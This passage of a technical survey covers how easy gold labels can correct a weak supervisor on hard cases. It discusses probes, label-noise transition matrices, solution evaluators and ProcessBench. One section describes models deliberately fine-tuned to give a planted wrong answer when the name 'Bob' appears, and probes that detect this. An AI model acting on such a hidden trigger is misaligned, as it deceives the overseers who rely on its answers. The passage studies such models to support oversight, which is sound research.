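2. A modest number of easy gold labels is enough to bring those answers out. The labels only have to show the model which task to do.
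3. No other rule fits the easy labels as well as giving the right answer does. If one did, the model might learn that rule and follow it on hard cases.

### Answers a model has before it sees labels

Some of the best evidence that models already represent right answers comes from a method that uses no gold labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label a set of cases by searching over possible labels. The search favors sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it enforces simple logic, such as that two different answers to one question can't both be right. They then used these labels for training.

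The result matched training on gold labels on two tasks: judging solutions to the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and judging answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Without examples, the pretrained models often did no better than guessing on these tasks. Since the search used no gold labels, the models must have learned to distinguish right from wrong answers mostly during pretraining.

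Neither task is very hard for people, but a third is. People who saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, correctly identified the man's post 60 percent of the time. The label-free method and training on gold labels both reached 80 percent. On this task, at least, the model could use information that people couldn't.

The method's accuracy stayed at chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because consistency could not reveal that preference. A few gold labels would probably have fixed this, so easy labels can help even when the model knows the subject. But they can only convey the parts of a labeling rule that come up in easy cases. If a grading guide has a special clause for incomplete proofs and every easy proof is complete, the easy labels contain no information about that clause.

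### Easy examples compared with hard ones

The strongest evidence that easy labels are enough comes from a January 2024 paper by Hase and colleagues, which compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones. They used four datasets: grade-school science questions (ARC), high-school and college questions in math and science (from MMLU), yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and GSM8K. They split the questions into easy and hard by six human measures of difficulty, where available, and by one measure based on the losses of smaller models.

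Their main model was Llama 2 70B, in the version without instruction tuning. They tried three ways of training it: putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, fitting a linear classifier to its internal activations, and fine-tuning it. The last two used 160 examples. They then tested the model only on hard questions and calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

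(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none).

With examples in the prompt, the results were as follows:

| Questions | Difficulty measure | Share of the benefit recovered (%), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | grade level | 96 ± 10 |
| ARC | expert rating | 98 ± 36 |
| ARC | type of cognitive skill | 100 ± 20 |
| MMLU math and science | high school or college | 97 ± 59 |
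| GSM8K | reasoning steps | 79 ± 60 |
| StrategyQA | reasoning steps | 72 ± 93 |

These figures are high, but outside ARC they are imprecise. The interval for StrategyQA includes zero, so that result alone doesn't show that the easy examples helped. The ratio is hard to measure because its denominator is often small. On MMLU questions of both levels, ten examples raised accuracy from 48.3 to 56.8 percent. With a gap that small, an error of a few points changes the ratio a great deal. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single row, since it held for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and for other measures of difficulty. Fine-tuning gave similar results on every dataset except GSM8K, where easy examples did worse.

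Hase and colleagues explained the pattern with roughly the first two premises above. They think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps because it represents truth in a way that doesn't depend on the subject or the difficulty. They also tested a less interesting explanation, that the examples only teach the answer format, by writing trivially simple questions in the same format and using those as examples. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format couldn't be the whole explanation.

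Training on easy labels can even work better than training on hard labels when the hard labels are unreliable. In one experiment on MMLU, the researchers mislabeled twice as large a share of the hard training questions as of the easy ones. Once the error rates reached 10 percent for easy questions and 20 percent for hard ones, the classifier trained on easy questions did better on the hard test than the one trained on hard questions. The researchers assumed the two-to-one ratio, but it isn't extreme, since the paper cites expert accuracy of at most 72 percent on difficult graduate-level questions.

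In another experiment, they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same budget, easy labels gave better results more often than not. The real difference in cost can be much larger when the hard examples are proofs.

In the study, transfer weakened when the gap in difficulty was large. The share recovered on college questions fell from 74 to 57 percent when the examples were third-grade science questions instead of eighth-grade ones. The researchers also couldn't check whether the models' pretraining data included the test questions. If it did, the models may have recalled some answers to hard questions, which they couldn't do when relabeling new ones.

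### Why a later study found less transfer

In November 2025, Kordi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They split each of six datasets into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one bin at a time, and tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine. Accuracy usually improved most on neighboring bins and less on bins further away. On distant bins, it sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on other easy questions, but its results got worse quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upward.

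The two studies differ in more than their results:

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | mostly human measures | results of thousands of models |
| Levels | two or three | ten |
| Main model | Llama 2 70B, not instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned |
| Training | 8 to 10 examples in the prompt, or 160 for fitting or fine-tuning | fine-tuning on a whole bin, about 75 to 1,200 examples |
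| Comparison | same model without examples, and with hard examples | same model before fine-tuning |

Kordi and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to how difficulty was measured and to their use of finer bins. Human and model difficulty agree only weakly, so the sets that people call easy and hard overlap in difficulty for models, and training on either would have similar effects. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because easy examples also did well when Hase and colleagues measured difficulty by smaller models' losses, although they used only three levels.

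The baseline matters at least as much. Llama 2 70B solved 4.8 percent of the GSM8K problems without examples and 56.2 percent with eight. Most of that gain must come from getting the model to do the task properly, which easy examples can do about as well as hard ones. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions and answer questions, so there was less of this gain left to make.

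Suppose a model without instruction tuning gets 40 percent of some hard questions right with no examples, 55 percent with easy examples and 56 percent with hard ones. The easy examples raise its score by 15 points, which is 94 percent of the 16-point gain from hard examples. If the instruction-tuned version gets 57 percent right before fine-tuning and 55 percent after fine-tuning on easy questions, the two models trained on easy questions produce equally accurate labels, but the second is a failure by Kordi and colleagues' measure because it lost 2 points.

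ARC may be a real example of this. Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain on ARC from training on any bin, easy or hard. They count this as a lack of transfer, but it is compatible with the earlier finding that easy and hard examples are about equally useful there.

They also left out the results for training and testing on the same bin, because the questions would have been identical, so their study has no direct equivalent of training on hard examples. Neighboring bins are the closest substitute, and they helped more than distant ones, so a disagreement remains. At least for these models, labels on questions of similar difficulty were more useful than labels on much easier ones.

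Some of the losses may come from fine-tuning itself. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse, so the researchers replaced many of those solutions with correct ones written by models. A similar mismatch between a dataset's style and the model's own could have lowered accuracy on other datasets, though it wouldn't explain why the losses grew with the gap in difficulty.

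Kordi and colleagues' hardest bins are also a severe test of the premise that the model already represents the right answer. These bins contain the questions that most models got wrong, and training on easy labels can't elicit an answer the model doesn't represent. A pool that is hard for people but not for models should behave more like Hase and colleagues' data, while Kordi and colleagues' results are the better guide if the pool is hard for models too. The spread of a model's repeated answers, which Zhou and colleagues used to measure difficulty, gives some indication of which kind of pool it is without requiring gold labels.

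### Reading answers from a model's activations

A model can give a wrong answer even when its internal activations contain the right one. This could happen if fine-tuning on weak labels had taught it to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, might still recover the right answer.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had deliberately made unreliable. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets of true-or-false questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, they learned to accept a sum with "Bob" in the prompt only if the sum's first digit was one too high.

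The researchers called the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. They trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones, so the probes had to generalize to harder questions and to a model that was giving wrong answers.

They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The best type of probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained to predict Bob's own answers and 0.87 for probes trained with right answers in Alice's contexts, including hard ones. It recovered 75 percent of the difference between 0.53 and 0.87. With training questions of every difficulty, it recovered 89 percent, so restricting the labels to easy questions moderately reduced performance.

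Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. The best type of probe recovered 92 percent of the gap on judging whether a review was positive, but 49 percent on subtraction and 40 percent on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Someone with only easy gold labels could not tell how much of the gap a probe had recovered on a new pool.

This is good evidence that training on easy labels can find the right answers to hard questions when the model represents them. It is weaker evidence that the model does represent them, because fine-tuning trained it to give the right answers in Alice's contexts. Some of the hard questions also weren't very hard. Three datasets used city population to measure difficulty, but it didn't predict how well the models did.

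### Other rules that fit the easy labels

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions, where the right answer and the model's answer were nearly always the same, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either one. Only Bob's questions distinguish the two. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer.

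The researchers addressed this by using the earliest layer where a probe's accuracy on easy questions nearly matched that of the best layer's probe. This rule needs only easy labels, but they chose it after seeing that middle layers transferred better, a finding that required gold labels for the hard questions. For most types of probe trained on gold labels, accuracy on easy questions was a poor predictor of accuracy on Bob's hard ones.

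A probe can fit easy labels almost perfectly and still get slightly different cases backwards. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was close to zero between the fourth and tenth layers, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one.

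A probe would behave this way if it had learned whether the city and the country belong together. That rule agrees with the truth except when a statement contains the word "not". Probes in the middle layers handled negation well but transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. All the facts involved were of the same simple kind, so the extra steps seem to have caused the poor transfer. Asking the model explicitly to judge correctness could improve transfer between simple factual tasks.

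The pool may also contain cues that never appear in the easy cases. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a very easy task, deciding whether one number is larger than another. They then used the probe to judge which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was right, and compared it with several methods that use no labels. In one version of the test, they added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

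This sentence lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activations. Professors never appear in the number comparisons, so training a probe on those labels can't teach it to ignore what a professor says.

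In a second test, the methods scored political statements from a fact-checking website. With a prompt about whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method, including the probe trained on number comparisons, gave scores that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

These results are a reason to keep the weak supervisor's mark out of the relabeling model's input. A confident comment from the grader could influence the model like the professor's opinion, and the model would then repeat the mistakes it is supposed to correct. Even without the mark, the cases themselves can still contain similar cues, such as a proof's claim to follow a well-known textbook.

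In Llama 3.1 70B, the same probe did surprisingly well at distinguishing safe from malicious sequences of computer commands, with an AUROC of 0.87. None of the label-free methods exceeded 0.75 when 99 percent or more of their training sequences were safe. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached only 0.67.

The difference fits a hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that transfer depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Mallen and colleagues likewise found better transfer in more capable models. Canavan and colleagues later cited the 2025 results as successful transfer from simple statements to harder multiple-choice questions, but Poulis and colleagues later described the transfer as strong for simple logical changes and weaker for difficult question sets.

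### Knowing which relabels to trust

Even a relabeling model that transfers well will get some hard cases wrong. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 hard yes-or-no questions. The weak supervisor gets 600 of them right, the relabeling model gets 800 right, and their errors are unrelated:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 480 | 120 |
| Supervisor wrong | 320 | 80 |

Replacing every weak label with the model's answer halves the number of wrong labels, from 400 to 200. It changes 440 labels, of which 320 were wrong and 120 were right. If we could identify those 120 and keep them, only 80 wrong labels would remain. Good average accuracy justifies replacing all the labels, but identifying the 120 requires a score that is lower when the model is wrong.

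Replacing all the labels with the model's answers helps only if the model is more accurate than the supervisor on the hard cases. Any model trained on easy examples can recover most of the benefit of training on hard ones and still mislabel most hard cases. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, easy examples recovered 79 percent of that benefit on hard GSM8K problems, but Llama 2 70B then solved only about a quarter of them. Newer models do far better on such problems, but a high recovery percentage still doesn't show that most of their labels are correct.

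We can choose which relabels to keep by setting a cutoff on the model's confidence. On easy cases, for example, answers with a confidence above 90 percent might be right 98 percent of the time. The same cutoff works on hard cases only if the model becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate.

We can't tell from AUROC whether this happens, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Suppose a probe scores every wrong hard solution between 0.6 and 0.7 and every right one between 0.8 and 0.9. Its AUROC is 1, but a cutoff of 0.5, chosen on easy solutions, would accept all the wrong ones. Mallen and colleagues' AUROC of 0.79 therefore shows that their probes ranked hard questions fairly well, but it doesn't determine where to put the cutoff.

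Canavan and colleagues tested confidence with an extreme case. They mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political statements that have no true answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the math and intermediate scores to the politics. They measured this with

relative confidence = (half the variance of the math scores) / (variance of all scores, with both kinds weighted equally).

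If the math and political scores have the same average, but the math scores have a variance of 4 and the political scores a variance of 1, relative confidence is 2 / 2.5, or 80 percent. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50 percent.

All the methods that used no gold labels on the target task, including the probe trained on number comparisons, scored below 60 percent. Some of them had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math, so they could rank solutions well and still give political opinions scores as extreme as those for arithmetic. A probe trained with labels for both kinds of statement did much better, which suggests that the model's activations distinguish the two kinds but that training on easy labels did not teach the probe to use the difference.

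The measure is flawed for this purpose because it also falls when a method gives the two kinds different average scores, as some methods did. Political opinions are also very different from hard problems with a definite answer. The result is still a warning that a relabeling model may answer ambiguous cases confidently even though the labeling rule doesn't determine an answer.

Mallen and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no labels on hard cases. They recorded how probes on every layer scored Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions with an unusual pattern of scores. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. A check like this could be used to detect when a model is answering unreliably. It isn't designed to catch ordinary mistakes, where the model doesn't have the right answer. It also needs its own cutoff,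 and a detector fitted only to easy questions may flag every hard question as unusual.

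## Models that detect or correct a weak supervisor's mistakes

A relabeling model produces its own answer to each case, while a detector decides whether a proposed label or solution for the case is wrong. Checking a proposal can take less knowledge than producing one, but language models aren't always better at checking than at solving.

A detector trained on gold labels can learn what a correct solution looks like, for example that a proof can't divide by a quantity that might be zero. It can also learn the weak supervisor's habits, for example that the grader rejects right answers written as unreduced fractions. The expert's 400 checks in the opening example contain much more information about solutions than about habits, because all 400 show a right or wrong solution but the grader made a mistake on only 28.

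Knowledge of correct solutions carries over to hard cases if mistakes there look like mistakes on easy ones and the detector can still follow the reasoning. It doesn't depend on the weak supervisor, so it stays useful with a new grader. Knowledge of the grader's habits carries over if the same circumstances keep producing its mistakes. A detector could then flag the grader's rejection of a fractional answer even in an Olympiad problem the detector couldn't solve. But this knowledge wouldn't help with a new grader, or with mistakes the grader makes only on hard problems.

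### Predicting a transition matrix for each case

The methods that model a supervisor's habits in most detail come from image classification. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, trained a network to output a separate transition matrix for each case. Their method uses no gold labels and has four steps:

1. Train a network briefly on the weak labels, so that it estimates the probability of each weak label for each case.
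2. Select the cases where one label's probability is above (1 + ρ) / 2, and treat that label as the true one. Here ρ is an upper limit on the probability that the supervisor wrongly gives a case that label.
3. Train a second network, the transition network, on the selected cases. It takes a case and outputs a matrix, and training adjusts it until the row for the presumed true label predicts the case's weak label.
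4. Run the transition network on every case in the pool, and train the final classifier with forward correction, using each case's own matrix.

The second step sets its cutoff at (1 + ρ) / 2 because a label that the supervisor gives with probability above this is more likely right than not. If a label has at most an even chance of being right for a case, the supervisor gives it correctly at most half the time and by mistake at most ρ/2 of the time, for a total of at most (1 + ρ) / 2.

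### Where hard cases drop out

The same cutoff tends to exclude hard cases. With two classes, if the supervisor errs on a case with probability *e*, the right label has probability 1 − *e*, which is above the cutoff only if *e* is below (1 − ρ) / 2. Yang and colleagues set ρ to 0.3, which excludes every case with an error rate of 35 percent or more. In the earlier example, the grader mislabeled 5 percent of easy solutions and 35 percent of hard ones. If the first network estimated the probabilities exactly, the cutoff would keep all the easy solutions and exclude all the hard ones.

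In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, the selected set also shrank quickly as noise increased. Of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the rule selected about 28,000 when 10 percent of the labels were wrong and about 8,000 when half were wrong. Between 94 and 98 percent of the inferred labels were correct, even though the choice of ρ didn't meet the guarantee's condition, because the researchers allowed error rates of up to 60 percent on individual images.

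The fourth step extrapolates by applying the transition network to the cases that the second step left out. Yang and colleagues state the assumption that the network will generalize to these cases if the same pattern causes the label noise in selected and unselected cases. A shared pattern is plausible for the unreduced fractions. It is much less plausible if the grader errs on hard problems because it can't solve them, since the selected cases would contain no examples of such errors.

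The network might still learn a trend, but it could be too shallow. Suppose the grader's error rate rises steadily from 2 percent on five-step solutions to 6 percent on fifteen-step ones, and the true rate on thirty-step solutions is 35 percent. Extending the line from the shorter solutions would give only 12 percent. The grader accepted 44 percent of the hard solutions in the earlier example, so the corrected estimate would be (0.44 − 0.12) / 0.76, or 42 percent right. The true figure is 30 percent, so this barely improves on the 43 percent estimated from the easy rates.

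Systematic errors cause a different problem. On physics problems where the sign convention matters, the misinformed supervisor's answer is predictable and wrong. A network could learn to predict it with near certainty, and the selection rule would then accept it as the true label. The transition network would learn that the supervisor is reliable on the problems it always gets wrong. Setting ρ to the supervisor's actual error rate on these problems would prevent this, but that rate is 100 percent, so ρ would be 1 and the rule would select nothing.

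Someone with gold labels could skip the selection and train the transition network on the gold set, which would prevent this second problem but not the first. If the gold cases are all easy, the matrices for hard cases are still extrapolations. Each gold case also directly informs only the matrix row for its true class. If most easy solutions are right and most hard ones are wrong, the false-positive rate matters most on hard solutions but is estimated from the fewest gold examples.

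### Assuming that similar cases have similar noise

Another way to limit the possible matrices is to assume that they change gradually from case to case. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that the closer two cases are, the more similar their matrices should be. They select confident cases with Yang and colleagues' rule and add a penalty to the training loss:

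sum of (difference between two neighbors' matrices)².

A case's neighbors are those of its seven nearest cases, measured by the network's internal features, that share its weak label. The method repeats selection throughout training, and the penalty applies only to selected cases, so it can directly affect a hard case only if a later round selects it.

The assumption could justify extending a noise estimate from easy cases to slightly harder ones with similar features. It is less plausible where difficulty changes abruptly. For example, two proofs may be identical except for one inequality that is obviously false in one and subtly false in the other. Their features would be close, but the grader might always catch the obvious mistake and almost never catch the subtle one.

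A second term in the loss pushes the matrices of neighbors apart if their weak labels differ. This is hard to reconcile with random errors. If the grader rejects 35 percent of a group of nearly identical correct solutions by chance, all of them have the same true matrix, but the term would push the matrices of the accepted and rejected solutions apart. The term makes more sense when the errors are systematic and the features indicate which cases they affect.

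### What the image experiments can show

Both groups tested their methods mainly on image datasets with labels they had corrupted themselves. Yang and colleagues drew each image's error rate at random from a bell curve around the target rate, so a blurry photograph was no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. The image's content affected only which wrong label it received. These experiments can show that a network learns which mistakes a supervisor makes, but not that it can learn how much more often the supervisor errs on hard cases.

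The two papers also disagree about how well the earlier method works. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Yang and colleagues: 10% noise | Yang and colleagues: 50% noise | Cheng and colleagues: 10% noise | Cheng and colleagues: 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.5 | 51.5 | 88.9 | 58.9 |
| Forward correction, one matrix | 72.4 | 52.3 | 91.7 | 65.9 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 81.7 | 59.2 | 90.5 | 63.3 |
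| Cheng and colleagues' method | not tested | not tested | 92.9 | 73.8 |

In Yang and colleagues' tests, separate matrices beat a single matrix by 9 points at the lower noise rate. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the same method did slightly worse than a single matrix at all five noise rates. Cheng and colleagues' uncorrected classifier was far more accurate than Yang and colleagues', so some of the original gain may have depended on weak training. On a dataset of house numbers, however, Cheng and colleagues found that Yang and colleagues' method did better than a single matrix at every noise rate.

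Clothing1M is better evidence because its labeling errors are real and affect roughly 38 percent of the labels. Each group reported about 73 percent accuracy for its own method and about 70 percent for forward correction with one matrix. Real errors are probably more common on harder images, but the papers report only average accuracy over the whole test set, so the gain could come entirely from the easier images.

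Yang and colleagues also compared their method, which keeps the weak labels but discounts them, with relabeling. To relabel, they trained a classifier on the selected confident cases, used it to relabel the whole pool, and trained on the result. On Clothing1M, relabeling gave 65.0 percent accuracy, which was worse than the 68.9 percent with no correction. The best version of their method gave 73.4 percent.

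Testing the extrapolation would require comparing predicted and actual error rates on the unselected cases. Both groups knew the true matrices for their artificial noise and measured how close their estimates came, but they averaged over selected and unselected images together.

### Learning corrections from their effect on gold cases

*Meta label correction* trains a network to correct labels based on how its corrections affect a classifier. At each step, the classifier makes a provisional update on the corrected labels. The method measures the updated classifier's loss on the gold cases and adjusts the correction network to reduce that loss. The classifier then makes its real update.

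If all the gold cases are easy, correcting the label on a hard case affects the gold loss only by changing the classifier's answers to easy ones. Suppose the network wrongly marks circular proofs as correct, and no gold case contains a circular argument. Training the classifier on those labels may leave the gold loss unchanged, so the network would get no training signal to stop producing them.

Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, criticize such methods for treating their own corrections as reliable, which can leave early mistakes in the training data. Their method also replaces labels when the classifier is confident, but it estimates a new transition matrix from gold cases at every step and applies it to all the pool labels, including the corrected ones. Training therefore discounts every correction to some degree.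 But the method uses one matrix for all cases, so if corrections are wrong more often on hard cases, it will discount those corrections too little.

### Evaluators trained on easier mathematics

Most work on language models has taken the other approach, training a detector to recognize correct solutions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reported an early and influential test of this. It used MATH, a set of competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and counted levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard.

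One study trained evaluators only on solutions to easy problems. Some learned to judge each step, some the whole solution, and some both. A model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and a vote weighted by the evaluator's score for each solution chose the final answer. Weighted voting beat ordinary majority voting, by a larger margin on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5 percent on the full 500-problem test set. Majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0 percent for models of that size fine-tuned only on easy problems.

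Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators transfer from easy to hard problems better than generators, the models that write the solutions. However, they assessed evaluators by the answers the evaluators helped choose, not by how often their verdicts were right. A larger gain on hard problems could also partly reflect more room for improvement. The generators also transferred well. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on easy problems solved 12.2 percent of the hard ones, compared with 13.0 percent for one fine-tuned on hard problems. With another set of training solutions, the figures were 14.9 and 15.3 percent.

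They also used the evaluators to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, including on hard problems without known answers. They tried PPO, which scores new solutions during training, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model with one attempt per problem. The first two rows use one set of training solutions, and the other five use another.

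| Training after fine-tuning on easy problems | Easy problems solved (%) | Hard problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (first set) | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| PPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| None (second set) | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| PPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| DPO on easy problems only, with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| DPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 49.6 | 10.7 |
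| DPO on all problems, with the evaluator and known answers | 47.9 | 12.2 |

The gains on hard problems were small. Judging from the scores, the test set had about 262 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9 to 16.0 percent means three more were solved. PPO raised the total number of problems solved by 26 in that comparison, 23 of them easy. The sixth row shows that adding hard problems can reduce accuracy. The evaluator's mistakes may have contributed to that drop, but they can't fully explain it, because accuracy on hard problems also fell when the researchers supplied the right final answers.

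A similar experiment on programming allows a closer look at how well an evaluator selects. The researchers trained it on introductory problems only, and it then chose one of 16 programs for each test problem. For a 34-billion-parameter model, the results were as follows:

| Problems | One attempt right (%) | Chosen program right (%) | At least one of 16 right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 19.0 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
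| Interview | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Competition | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

The evaluator doubled the success rate on interview problems, so its training on introductory ones was useful there. When at least one program was correct, it chose a correct one about 68 percent of the time on introductory problems, 58 percent on interview problems and 38 percent on competition problems, though the last figure comes from only eight cases. The same calculation for a 7-billion-parameter model gives about half at every level. Harder problems also have fewer correct programs among the 16, so even an equally accurate evaluator would choose wrongly more often.

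### From school mathematics to Olympiad problems

ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' set of 3,400 model-written solutions with expert labels, tests the verdicts directly. A detector has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which it finds the exact first error and the percentage of correct solutions that it passes. The harmonic mean is low if either percentage is low, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything or nothing.

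The first three detectors below are *process reward models*, which are trained to score each step. The other three are general language models prompted to find the error.

| Detector | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
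| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

All of them did much worse on the two Olympiad-level sets than on grade-school problems, except o1-mini, which lost about 11 points. The detectors in the second and third rows both have 7 billion parameters and are built on Qwen2.5-Math models. The Skywork model scored slightly higher on grade-school problems, but its score on Omni-MATH was less than half of the other's. Anyone who chose between them with easy gold labels would have picked the worse one for hard problems.

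The better of the two detectors was trained on PRM800K, a set of human-written step labels for solutions to MATH problems. Zheng and colleagues suspect that automatic step labels transfer less well. Math-Shepherd, for example, labels a step by how often a model continuing from it reaches the right final answer. A faulty step can still lead to a right answer, and the experts found this far more often on harder problems. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations.

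A badly placed cutoff explains only a little of the decline. Zheng and colleagues turned the Skywork models' scores into verdicts with the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K. When they instead chose the best cutoff for each set, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. The rest of the decline occurred because the model's scores were much less informative on hard problems.

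Some of the decline comes from the test itself. Flawed solutions average 5.3 steps in the GSM8K set and 8.6 in the Omni-MATH set, so finding the exact step is harder even when a detector correctly judges that a solution contains an error. The Olympiad-level sets also exclude the weakest models' solutions, and stronger models make mistakes that graders tend to miss. But on the harder sets the detectors also wrongly flagged more of the correct solutions, which have no wrong step to locate. GPT-4o accepted 91.2 percent of the correct solutions on GSM8K and 65.6 percent on Omni-MATH.

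The result for o1-mini suggests that better reasoning can remove most of the loss in performance at this level of difficulty. This may not extend to hard problems in general, because much newer models still accepted many of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' undergraduate set. Those proofs have no easy counterpart, however, so the results don't measure a drop from easy to hard.

### Good enough to select, too inaccurate to relabel

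On hard problems, Sun and colleagues' evaluators were useful, while most detectors in ProcessBench did badly. Both findings can be true because choosing an answer requires much less accuracy than labeling every solution.

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a hard problem. Twenty have the right answer, 25 share the same wrong answer, and the remaining 55 have various other wrong answers. An evaluator accepts 60 percent of the right solutions and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Majority voting picks the common wrong answer, by 25 votes to 20. If only accepted solutions count, the right answer wins by 12 votes to about 7 or 8.

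The evaluator's verdicts make poor labels, though. It rejects 8 right solutions and accepts 24 wrong ones, so 32 of its 100 labels are wrong, while rejecting every solution would get only 20 wrong. The vote works because it combines many verdicts, and the right answer only has to beat each wrong answer separately. The evaluator also compares solutions to the same problem, so it can help even if it scores all solutions to hard problems too low.

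In this example, accepting every solution that gives the vote's winning answer and rejecting the rest would label all 100 correctly. But this method needs short final answers that can be compared, which proofs don't have. It also fails if the evaluator accepts a particular mistake too often. If the evaluator accepted 60 percent of the solutions with the common wrong answer, that answer would win by 15 votes to 12, and every correct solution would be rejected.

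Without a vote, a detector has to be accurate enough to improve individual labels. Suppose a weak supervisor has accepted a group of solutions, and we change the label of every solution that a detector flags. This corrects the flawed solutions it catches but spoils the labels of the right ones it flags by mistake. The labels improve only if

flawed share of the accepted solutions > false alarms / (false alarms + catches),

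where "false alarms" is the share of correct solutions that the detector flags and "catches" is the share of flawed ones. Zheng and colleagues' results give these break-even points:

| Detector | Break-even share on GSM8K (%) | Break-even share on Omni-MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 5 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 8 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 43 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22 | 81 |

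If 20 percent of the accepted solutions to Olympiad-level problems were flawed, relabeling with o1-mini would improve the labels, but relabeling with any of the other models would probably make them worse. The true break-even points are somewhat lower, because ProcessBench counts an error as detected only if the model finds the exact step. But flawed solutions that a weak supervisor has already accepted may be harder to detect than those in ProcessBench, which would raise the break-even points.

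The decision therefore depends on how many of the accepted hard solutions are flawed, and estimates from easy gold labels can badly misstate this share. In the earlier example, the easy rates implied that 6 percent of the accepted hard solutions were wrong, but the true share was 56 percent. Someone relying on the 6 percent estimate would reject a detector as good as o1-mini, although even one as inaccurate as GPT-4o would have improved the labels.

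## Example and source weights learned from easy gold labels

A detector that is too inaccurate for relabeling can still help decide which weak labels to trust less. An example weight sets how much to trust the label on a single case, while a *source weight* sets how much to trust a weak supervisor, which matters when several supervisors disagree about the same case.

### Weights from gradients

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, give a case more weight if training on it would lower the loss on the gold set. Their method repeats four steps throughout training:

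1. Take a small batch of pool cases and work out the direction in which training on each one would move the model's parameters. This direction is the gradient of the case's loss with its sign reversed.
2. Work out the average direction for the gold cases.
3. Give each pool case a weight equal to the dot product of its direction and the gold direction, or zero if the product is negative. Then scale the weights in the batch so that they add up to 1.
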